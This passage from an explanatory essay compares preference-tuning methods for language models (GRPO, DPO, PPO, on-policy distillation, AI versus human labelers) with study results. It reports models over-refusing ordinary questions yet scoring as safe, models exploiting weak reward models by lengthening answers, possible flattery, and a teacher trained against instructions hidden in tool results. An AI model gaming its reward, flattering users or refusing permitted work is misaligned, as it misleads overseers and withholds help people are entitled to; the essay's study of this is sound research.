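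$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers and $A_i$ is the advantage, which determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. If one of four answers to a math problem is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The right answer then has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong answer has −0.25. Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores, but the Olmo team left this step out because the division gives too much weight to problems that are very easy or very hard.

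GRPO needs fewer models than PPO because it replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of responses. The Olmo team also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it didn't need a reference copy of that model. Code could check the answers to about 80% of the reasoning model's prompts, so those prompts didn't need a reward model either. For them, the team needed only one of PPO's four models, the one being trained.

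A Qwen model scored the answers on the other 20%, which were general chat. The developers report that removing the drift penalty did not lead to overoptimization. That is more reassuring for mathematics, where a correct answer is hard to fake, than for chat. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that uses an LLM judge, rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO. It then fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning and to 69.1 when the team continued the run, erasing the gain from DPO. Over the same stages, the model's score on IFBench, which uses code to check whether a model follows unfamiliar instructions, rose from 34.4 after DPO to 47.6 and then 68.1.

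Online reinforcement learning still took a lot of computing, mostly because the model had to generate so much text. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated answers and eight did the training, but those eight spent 75% of their time waiting for answers. The team sped this up by starting a new answer as soon as a slot became free, instead of waiting for the longest answer in a batch, and by updating the model without stopping answers in progress. One early run took 14 days on nine machines to go through the data once, or 126 machine-days. After these changes, a pass took seven days on five machines, or 35 machine-days.

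The choice of method seems to have changed when the tools did, as we would expect if cost drove it. But reinforcement learning had also become more useful, because developers had found that training on checkable problems improved reasoning. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed. Cost clearly did limit the Olmo team, which stopped the longer run after 2,300 steps for lack of computing power, although performance was still improving.

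The team also kept DPO, because DPO and reinforcement learning worked best in sequence. In single runs with the seven-billion-parameter model, the benchmark average was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. According to Lambert, Liquid AI's LFM2, from November 2025, was also trained with a version of DPO before a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

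### NVIDIA's AI judges learned from people

NVIDIA makes the chips that most developers have to buy or rent, so its methods help show what a company does when computing power is relatively easy to get. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a stage of RLHF that used GRPO with freshly generated answers. The scores came from a 235-billion-parameter generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two answers before scoring them. NVIDIA chose this kind because earlier research had found that it generalizes better than the usual Bradley–Terry reward model and is harder to exploit.

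They trained the judge on HelpSteer3, an open dataset of human comparisons, on votes from visitors to a website that compares chatbots, and on some synthetic safety data. For each pair, the judge gave both answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranked the pair on a scale from 1, where the first answer is far better, to 6, where the second is. Its reward in training was

$$R=-10\,I-|p_1-g_1|-|p_2-g_2|-|p_r-g_r|$$

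where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_r$ are the judge's two scores and its ranking, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_r$ are the values in the data, and $I$ is 1 if the judge got the output format wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data rates the answers 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2. If the judge gives 3 and 2 with a ranking of 3, it gets −2.

Calling the resulting labels either human or AI would be misleading, because a model produces each one but was trained to imitate people's comparisons, as reward models have been since the beginning of RLHF. The model that judged harmfulness in Constitutional AI had no such training. When a training report says that a model did the judging, we also need to ask what that model was trained on.

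NVIDIA limited the number of comparisons used to train Nano. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments, which the developers called prohibitively expensive. They instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took only 16 judgments and still connected every answer to the others. With 128 prompts per training step, this cut the number of judgments per step from 15,360 to 2,048.

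Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on another NVIDIA model, described a return to the more expensive method of comparing all pairs, to get a better training signal. The team still reused Nano's preference data and the same Qwen judge, which was convenient.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes putting even more resources into judging. As NVIDIA's models became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller than the model in training. The developers therefore built a new judge from Ultra itself, which has 550 billion parameters, whereas InstructGPT's developers had settled for a small reward model.

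NVIDIA's new judge is convenient as well as powerful because it can apply principles that its users write. After each round of training, the developers looked for weaknesses in chat and collected data to fix them. They could then give the judge different principles instead of training a new one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its constitution in 2022, but NVIDIA used the idea to guide a very expensive system.

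Lambert lists Nemotron 3 among the models that used DPO, combined with a related method in one offline stage. But Nemotron 3 Nano's developers report that the model wrote new answers throughout its RLHF stage. Lambert may have meant a different stage or another model in the family, though the developers' account is the better guide to Nano's RLHF stage.

### On-policy distillation

In 2026, several developers added a stage that uses neither preference pairs nor a single score for the whole answer. In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and a teacher model evaluates every token of it. The signal for a token is

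$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the token the student wrote, $s_t$ is the prompt and everything the student had written up to that point, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 80%, the signal is 0.47 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it only 5%, the signal is −2.3.

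Developers had long trained models on answers written by a stronger model. A student model trained this way learns only how to continue good text. Once it makes a mistake, it has to continue text that its training data never covered, so further mistakes become more likely. Lambert explains this with a result from imitation learning. If a student errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ per step on the teacher's text, its total error over $L$ steps of its own text can grow in proportion to $\epsilon L^2$. Training the student on its own text reduces this to $\epsilon L$. For an error rate of 0.1% and an answer of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constants, the first expression gives 1,000 errors, so nearly every token could be wrong, while the second gives one error. Lambert calls this an analogy because a token in a language model is rarely just right or wrong.

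*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline built around on-policy distillation. The developers trained a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. They then used distillation to combine the experts' skills in a single model. Lambert also lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models trained with forms of distillation, and credits Xiaomi with introducing the version with several teachers.

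NVIDIA used that version for Ultra, with more than ten teachers. The developers first trained the model with reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks at once. As they added tasks, each field had fewer examples in every batch, and the fields became hard to balance. Specialized teachers solved this, and the model learned more from each answer because it received a signal for every token. The reinforcement learning stage needed 16 answers per prompt, whereas distillation needed one, and the developers found no benefit from more. Distillation therefore saves a lot of sampling, but it requires training the teachers first.

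Lambert notes that the method also helps large organizations divide the work, because different groups can each train a teacher and the organization can merge their work at the end. But the student and teacher normally have to divide text into tokens in the same way, he adds, so the method works best within one developer's family of models. A small group can download a Qwen model's answers for DPO much more easily than it can use Qwen as a token-by-token teacher for a model of a different design. Developers that can afford their own teachers have moved to a method that others can't readily copy, as we would expect if cost shaped the choice of method.

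How this affects human grounding depends on the teacher. Ultra's chat teacher went through several rounds of RLHF, so the student learned from a model that had learned from a judge. Another teacher was trained to resist instructions hidden in documents and tool results. Models wrote the attacks and a program checked whether the teacher had carried out the attacker's request, so no one had to judge individual answers. Automation makes sense here because a program can detect exactly which action the model took. Chat has no such test, and more steps now separate the student from a person's choice between two answers.

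### Human preference data as a competitive advantage

Lambert says that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a "moat", a protection against competitors. If he is right, the richest developers have kept using the expensive data, as we would expect if cost drove the choice of method. The high price might even be part of the appeal, since data that anyone could generate for a few hundred dollars would give no one an advantage.

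There is little public evidence for this. Lambert doesn't say which laboratories he means or how much data they buy, and a company that considers its data an advantage has good reason not to describe it. He also suggests that the advantage might come more from users' prompts, or from implicit feedback in how they use a product, than from paid comparisons. The grounding would still be human, but it would come from users' cases and reactions rather than from annotators applying a written standard. The strongest published support for the claim is Llama 3, for which Meta bought new comparisons through six rounds when AI labels were already available. NVIDIA's reliance on human comparisons to train its judge also fits, although it used open datasets, which competitors can download too.

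Lambert is well placed to know how developers work, but he is not neutral. He helped build Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and much of this history of DPO comes from him. But his view of DPO's present role is unflattering to those models. He thinks DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that it helps most in recipes like Olmo's, which mix training data from many teachers. He also thinks most laboratories have the engineers to do something better. He calls these points hypotheses, and the recipes fit them reasonably well.

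### Weighing cost against other explanations

The table lists each recipe with the main reason its developers or Lambert gave for it. For Llama 2, it lists the historical circumstances instead.

| Model | Labeler | Source of the answers | Algorithm | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 2023 | Human annotators | Meta's own models | PPO | Came out before DPO worked well in practice |
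| Zephyr and Tülu 2, 2023 | AI judge | Other models | DPO | Lambert: open groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Human annotators | Meta's latest models | DPO | Meta: less computation and better results |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | GPT-4o | Several models, including the one in training | DPO, then reinforcement learning | *Olmo 3*: preference tuning was meant to match human preferences |
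| SmolLM3, 2025 | None, the stronger model's answer wins | Two models of different strength | DPO | Lambert: better performance from a simple pipeline |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | None for most pairs, GPT-4.1 for some | Mainly two Qwen models | DPO, then a form of GRPO | *Olmo 3*: more imitation had stopped helping |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 2025 | AI judge trained partly on human comparisons | The model in training | GRPO | *Nemotron 3 Nano*: this kind of judge is harder to exploit |
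| Nemotron-Cascade 2, 2026 | AI judge, with Nano's data | The model in training | Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation | *Nemotron-Cascade 2*: comparing all pairs improves the signal |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Reward models for each field, then teachers | The models in training | GRPO, then on-policy distillation | *DeepSeek-V4*: to combine separate experts |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | AI judges and code, then teachers | The models in training | GRPO, then on-policy distillation | *Nemotron 3 Ultra*: mixing many tasks diluted the signal for each |

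Developers seldom give price as their main reason for choosing a method, although Meta's mention of computation is close to a price argument. The timing suggests that better judges were important at the start. AI labels became common soon after GPT-4 appeared, and Lambert says weaker models could not have done the labeling. But better judges don't explain why the same developers chose DPO, which also works with human labels, or account for the preference pairs in SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, which were made without a judge. By then, developers needed strong and weak models whose answers they could use freely.

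Faster iteration is harder to separate from cost. An experiment that takes a day instead of six weeks is also cheaper, and a small team may care about both. Lambert mentions speed alongside price when he explains why synthetic data spread. Llama 3 shows that a company with enough money to keep annotators working can repeat its training many times with human labels. A small group can't afford to do that, so for such a group the speed of iteration is mostly a matter of cost.

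Ready-made data and tools explain a surprising amount about which methods teams choose. The Olmo 3 team took 32,778 of the prompts for its reasoning version from UltraFeedback, two years after that dataset came out. The Cascade team reused Nano's data, judge and method of combining scores. Licenses also matter. NVIDIA used only the chatbot votes it could use commercially, and the Olmo team removed data with unclear or noncommercial terms. Label prices don't reflect these factors, but a team with a deadline will often start with data and methods that already work and that its lawyers allow.

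Developers most often say they chose a method because it gave better results, and I think this explains much of what the richer ones did. Cost alone would not have led NVIDIA to build a larger judge or the Olmo team to add weeks of reinforcement learning. But which method looks better depends on the test. Meta's example of DPO's advantage was IFEval, which uses code to check whether a model followed instructions. Most of the benchmarks for Olmo 3 have right answers or automatic checks, and an LLM judge scored its chat. A method can improve these scores even if people would like the answers less, or if it makes the model more likely to flatter them. The low cost of automatic evaluation may therefore have influenced the choice of training method even where developers could afford any method.

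These reports also come from the people whose choices they explain. A team has some reason to present a method as the one that worked best rather than the one it could manage in time, although the Olmo developers were open about where they ran out of computing power. The claim that cost drove method choice rests on these reports and the recollections of a researcher who helped build two of the models. Interviews or surveys could test it better by asking practitioners which methods they considered and what they would have done with ten times the budget.

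## Experiments that change the training algorithm

Meta reported that DPO beat PPO for Llama 3, but one team's training report can't show whether other teams would find the same. Several research groups have compared the algorithms under more controlled conditions, usually by training the same starting model on the same preference pairs with each algorithm. Most found that standard DPO did worse, with results ranging from a deficit of about one point on a broad set of benchmarks to complete failure on competitive programming. Much of the difference seems to come from training on answers collected beforehand rather than from the DPO loss itself.

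### PPO's gain beside the gain from better data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets and tested each version on 11 benchmarks covering factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. They also compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to equal size. They trained PPO's reward model on the same labeled pairs that DPO used.

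| Dataset | Source of the labels | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | AI | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

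PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data mattered much more, since DPO scored 6.3 points higher with the best of these datasets than with the worst. Even a small change to the labels improved DPO's score by as much as switching to PPO did on average. Averaging GPT-4's separate UltraFeedback scores, instead of using its single overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0.

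PPO helped most with coding, by 2.9 points, and reasoning, by 1.3, but truthfulness fell by 2.5. Safety rose by an average of 2.3 points, nearly all of it from the Chatbot Arena dataset. On the other four datasets, the two algorithms' safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points.

The PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. If both used the same number of chips, PPO needed roughly nine times as much chip time. Generating answers took up over 95% of PPO's training time. Ivison and colleagues cut a 60-hour run to 12 hours by sampling answers in larger batches, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's.

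The paper also reports two different averages, 62.2 and 61.7, for what it describes as the same PPO set-up. A gain of 0.7 on any one dataset could therefore be noise, although PPO's lead on all five makes a real advantage more likely. In the time one PPO run took, a developer could have tried DPO on about nine datasets, which would probably help more if they didn't yet have good preference data.

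### Much larger losses on code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO did moderately better than DPO on dialogue. The researchers used each method to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's human comparisons, then had GPT-4 compare the answers to 100 prompts. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties.

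DPO did far worse on code. A supervised Code Llama model with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2% of the test set in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO reduced it to zero, with the model writing meaningless fragments of code.

Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers to learn from. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, the supervised model solved 38.6% when allowed five attempts. Iterative DPO lowered this to 34.2% and PPO raised it to 44.4%. PPO's advantage depended on model size, however. A seven-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% with PPO and 30.0% with supervised fine-tuning alone.

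These coding results are weaker evidence about ordinary preference tuning than they seem to be. PPO got an exact reward for each new program by running it against test cases. For CodeContests, DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which gave no information about the model's own mistakes.

PPO also needed careful settings. With a batch of 64 answers, it reduced the score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues then made three changes:

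- They rescaled the advantages within each batch to a standard range, which brought the score back to 38.1%.
- They used a much larger batch, which raised it to 42.3%.
- They let the reference copy slowly follow the model in training, so that the drift penalty held it back less, which raised it to 44.4%.

A comparison using only the first version would have made iterative DPO look far better than PPO for code. The same changes made little difference on dialogue, where PPO's score from a separate reward model rose from 0.706 to 0.718. DPO scored 0.611.

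### Fresh answers matter more than the loss

PPO differs from standard DPO both in its loss and in training on answers that the current model has just written. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the loss the same and changed only the answers. They used IPO, the DPO variant with a target for the gap between chosen and rejected answers. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs. The online version trained on new pairs written by the current model and labeled by a preference model. That preference model had learned only from the original pairs, so the online version had no extra human judgments to learn from.

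Online training still reached higher peak quality on all four datasets, and generally did better for the same amount of drift from the starting model. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training but only one fixed set for online training, so better tuning of the online method can't explain the result. They measured quality with another preference model in place of human judges.

Models trained offline were better than models trained online at telling which of two existing answers the labels favored, but they wrote worse answers. A developer who only checks how well a DPO model predicts held-out preferences could therefore choose the wrong model. Tang and colleagues tested whether the offline data was too narrow or its answers too poor, but neither convincingly explained the gap in answer quality. The gap also remained with larger models. Offline training did improve when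 the dataset was built from answers similar to those the starting model would write.

By 2025, many online comparisons used GRPO, which replaces PPO's critic with the average score of a group of answers. Dropping the critic seems to have little effect on accuracy. *AgentArk* (2026) trained models with PPO and GRPO against the same kind of fixed reward model, and their accuracy differed by less than 0.7 points on every test.

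The clearest evidence about freshness comes from a Meta paper, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model separately on math and on chat. A program checked the final math answers, and a reward model scored the chat answers. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training. In semi-online DPO, the researchers updated the model that wrote the answers every few training steps, and in online DPO they updated it after every step. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks in the table.

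| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

DPO did about as well as GRPO when it trained on fresh answers. On math, updating every 100 steps was enough to score 58.9, though this was unstable on chat. Semi-online training also keeps some of offline DPO's convenience, because the developer can generate many answers in parallel between updates. The offline pairs had come from the starting model, so the loss in quality came from continuing to use them as the model changed.

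These gains depended on automatic labels, because Lanchantin and colleagues generated new answers every few steps and human annotators could hardly have kept up.

Results from 2026 are less consistent about how far the advantage extends. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared algorithms in about 240 training runs, using shared code and Qwen models of four sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, a model trained with a form of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and one trained with DPO scored 49.1%. The models had trained on problems from the same source. Scores for the five methods tested were within 0.54 points of each other on harder competition problems and within 0.47 on general benchmarks. Li concluded that the algorithm matters most where a score depends on formatting the answer correctly.

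At seven billion parameters, the ranking of the offline methods reversed, and SimPO went from last place to first. Li tested no online methods at that size, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept their advantage. Li also compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss at 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, which supports Lambert's view that the choice among variants matters little.

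Formatting was also the problem in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), where a model had to write sound settings in a fixed format. When trained using offline DPO with a weak drift penalty, the model broke the format. With GRPO, it always followed the format, even without a drift penalty, because any malformed answer immediately received a negative reward.

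Developers haven't settled on one approach. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an October report on a family of open models, describes tests of offline DPO, online DPO and ways of combining them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) still uses iterative DPO as the strong baseline for a new offline method.

### Why a fair comparison is hard

An experiment can give each algorithm the same preference pairs and still train and tune them differently. For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained PPO for five passes over the data and DPO for two. For code, they used 16 passes for PPO and one for DPO, because DPO had made the model worse. They picked the best PPO checkpoint on validation data and the best of several batch sizes for DPO. These choices were sensible, but more work on DPO might have narrowed the gap.

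PPO also differs from DPO in using a separate reward model. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. When they used each to pick the best of 16 answers, the gain over the starting model rose from 5.8 points to 10.3. After PPO training, the larger reward model raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, although GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. Part of PPO's advantage over DPO can therefore come from a larger reward model, which adds to the developer's costs.

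PPO can also learn from prompts that have no labeled answers. With the larger reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, the score on that benchmark reached 62%, compared with 46% before preference tuning. DPO would have needed labeled pairs to use those prompts. They give PPO an unfair advantage if the aim is to compare only the loss functions, though they are still useful to a developer who wants better math performance.

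Tang and colleagues compared methods at equal drift, and Ivison and colleagues compared them using equal numbers of labels, but neither group matched the amount of computation. For a small developer, the useful comparison would give DPO the time that PPO spends on sampling, to use for more data, more tuning or a few rounds of fresh answers. DPO would probably look better in that test than in these two.

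### What the experiments show about human grounding

Most of these experiments relied on benchmarks and AI judges, but Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare the finished dialogue models, with four raters for each pair of answers. The raters preferred PPO to DPO by 45% to 29%, but PPO to iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%. If the human comparison used 100 prompts, as the GPT-4 comparison did, chance could easily explain the smaller gap. GPT-4's judgments matched the human raters' only about 60% of the time, so they are a weak substitute.

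The same researchers found that the choice of algorithm had a much larger effect on safety. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset with expert labels for helpfulness and safety, and preferred the safer answer whenever either answer in a pair was unsafe. A separate model judged 41.6% of the starting model's answers to be safe. Training on the same labels raised this to 55.4% with DPO and 99.5% with PPO.

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the safety rate to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Repeated rounds of training on fresh answers labeled by a reward model raised it to 99.9%. But the models trained on filtered pairs or in repeated rounds gave much less helpful answers than PPO's. A high safety rate can also be misleading, because refusing to answer counts as safe. When Xu and colleagues trained PPO on the filtered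 pairs, the model often refused to answer questions, yet its safety rate was 94.9%.

A safer model isn't necessarily closer to its labelers' preferences. Ivison and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. If so, PPO's better safety score on that dataset means it followed them less closely than DPO did, though most developers would welcome that.

Win rates can also mislead when the same AI labels the training data and judges the results, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval. When Ivison and colleagues weakened PPO's drift penalty, AlpacaEval scores rose while GSM8K scores fell. They attribute this partly to the model learning GPT-4's preferences. Online training can also exploit a reward model more thoroughly than offline training. In the Meta experiments, chat answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores,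 and online DPO on chat data alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

To test fidelity directly, researchers would ask the original labelers to compare the finished models on new prompts, using the same instructions they followed when labeling. OpenAI did something close to this with InstructGPT in 2022, a year before DPO appeared.

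## Experiments that change who labels

Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment on replacing human labelers with an AI judge. They took pairs of answers that people had already labeled, had Google's PaLM 2 label them again, and trained a model on each set of labels. Human raters then judged the finished models. The prompts, answers and reinforcement learning algorithm stayed the same, so the results show the effect of the labeler. Other experiments on AI labels usually change the answers or prompts as well, and many use an AI judge to score the results.

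### The same pairs with new labels

Lee and colleagues used 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from OpenAI and two sets of more than 40,000 comparisons from Anthropic, one labeled for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model against each reward model. Raters ranked the summaries and the answers from the helpfulness task. Three people rated each of about 2,000 items.

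| Comparison | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels, adjusted for length | 47% | 50% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and raters tend to like longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the win rates over the starting model to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels, so length accounted for more than half of the improvement in summaries.

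AI labels did better than human labels on harmlessness. Raters marked 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. They judged each answer on its own and only for harm, so a model could have improved its score by becoming evasive, as Anthropic's earlier assistant had.

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. On held-out comparisons, they were right 74.2% of the time for summaries and 67.8% for helpfulness, compared with 79.3% and 76.0%. But people liked the finished models equally well, so a developer who rejected AI labels because of the lower accuracy could be giving up a cheaper method that works just as well.

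Even poor labels produced a good model. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, the smallest model picked the same position 56% of the time. But people preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. After the length adjustment, the figure was 59%, the same as with the larger judge. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) also found that feedback from a small model closely matched or surpassed human feedback. In some cases, a task-specific judge with 125 million parameters did better than GPT-4, which was only prompted.

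Another test by Lee and colleagues suggests that small differences in label quality matter. They labeled the summaries using two prompts, which produced labels that matched human preferences 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. People preferred the model trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after the length adjustment. This is hard to reconcile with the small judge's success, and the researchers warn that comparing two models isn't enough to draw a firm conclusion. The 78.0% figure may also overstate how often the AI judge agrees with people, because it covers only pairs on which the human labeler was confident.

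The raters in this study weren't the people who labeled the data for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the experiment shows that training on AI labels can please a new group of people as much as training on human labels does on these tasks. It doesn't show that the model kept the original labelers' preferences, or that an AI judge would do as well on questions that ordinary raters can't assess.

### Preferred answers that fail more often

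Li and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO on labels from GPT-3.5. About 20 outside annotators judged its answers to 240 Chinese prompts without knowing which model had written them. They said which of two answers they preferred and whether each was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

| Model | Satisfactory answers | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
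| Starting model | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Basic AI labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Basic AI labels, middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Basic AI labels, late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Staged AI labels, middle of training | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Midway through training on basic labels, annotators preferred the new model's answers to the starting model's but found fewer of them satisfactory. Most of the wins came from better style in answers that were already right. When asked what Molly paid for a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, both models correctly answered $28.75, and annotators preferred the new model's answer because it showed how it had worked out the tip. But when asked for the next line of a classical poem, the starting model gave only the line, while the new model added a long commentary that got the poem wrong.

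The basic labels were least reliable on problems with a right answer. GPT-3.5's labels agreed with human checkers on 78.1% of open questions but only 55.6% of math problems and 48.1% of multiple-choice questions, the last no better than tossing a coin. The labels tended to reward detail and style even when the answer was wrong.

Li and colleagues corrected this with a staged procedure for math and multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 first compares each answer with a known solution, and any correct answer ranks above any wrong one. GPT-3.5 judges the reasoning only when both answers are correct. If both are wrong, the pair counts as a tie and has no effect on training. Agreement with human checkers rose to 80.0% on math and 82.2% on multiple choice.

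Better labels didn't always lead to better answers. The starting model gave satisfactory answers to 25% of math prompts, and training on either kind of label left that share unchanged. On multiple choice, the share was 60% for the starting model, 55% with basic labels and 75% with staged ones. Each category had only 20 prompts, so one answer changes the result by five points. Even the overall drop with basic labels was only 11 answers out of 240, which could be chance. But the model trained on basic labels also fell from 47.3 to 39.4 on the average of four standard benchmarks after 360 training steps, while the one trained on staged labels stayed at 47.3.

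This study has no model trained on human labels, so it doesn't show whether people would have avoided the problem. The staged run also included 1,000 extra pairs for harmful prompts. The study does show that an AI judge can do much better with an outside standard, in this case the known solutions, most of which come with public datasets. Where no one has written down the right answer, a developer would have to pay someone to supply it, which reduces the savings from AI labels.

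### Do AI comparisons add anything to imitation?

The format of AI feedback comes from RLHF, in which people compare answers because comparing is easier than writing. But a language model can write an answer as easily as it can judge one. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether a developer with access to GPT-4 should use it to compare answers or to write them.

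Many open models at the time were trained on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then on comparisons made by GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this two-step training with several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of a set of prompts from real chatbot conversations, then used DPO with GPT-4's labels on the rest. On AlpacaEval, this typically raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone.

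But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, without any comparisons, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage, adding its comparisons helped little or not at all. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. Much of the apparent gain from AI feedback therefore came from replacing a weaker teacher with a stronger one.

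A simulation by the same researchers helps explain why. They ranked 100 possible answers from worst to best. The student's answers centered on the 40th percentile and the teacher's on the 80th. Training the student on comparisons of its own answers improved it, but its best answers were so rare that the labels carried little information about them. Training it to imitate the teacher improved it much more. In the real experiments, Sharma and colleagues gave AI feedback a better chance by including one answer from the teacher in each pair.

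Imitation can also be cheaper than AI preference labeling. At 2023 GPT-4 prices, writing a 300-token answer to a 100-token question would have cost about $0.021. Comparing two answers of that length in both orders would have cost $0.042, not counting any instructions or written reasoning. For a small developer with a much stronger model to copy, AI preference labels could therefore be both more expensive and less effective.

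This doesn't apply to a developer who has no stronger model to copy. Lee and colleagues tested that case by having an exact copy of the starting PaLM 2 model score answers during training, so imitating the judge would have taught the trained model nothing. Human raters still preferred the trained model's helpful answers to the starting model's 66% of the time. AI judgments can therefore provide a benefit beyond imitation, though in this test the judge scored answers out of 10 instead of comparing pairs.

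Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback. People can often recognize a better answer than they could write, so human comparisons can contain information that human demonstrations lack.

### What a fixed budget buys

A fair comparison for a developer with limited money would give each labeler the same budget rather than the same number of pairs. Banerjee and colleagues made this comparison for helpfulness and summarization. They estimated that a human pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic pair one or two cents, so the same budget buys 65 to 130 times as many synthetic pairs.

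| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,150 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

An eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model generated the synthetic pairs by playing both a user and an assistant. It got a randomly chosen persona for each conversation, to vary the topics, and wrote two versions of the final answer. Qwen3-32B then compared the two versions 32 times, with their order randomized, and the version it chose most often was labeled as preferred. For summaries, the Tülu model wrote an imitation Reddit post and two summaries of it.

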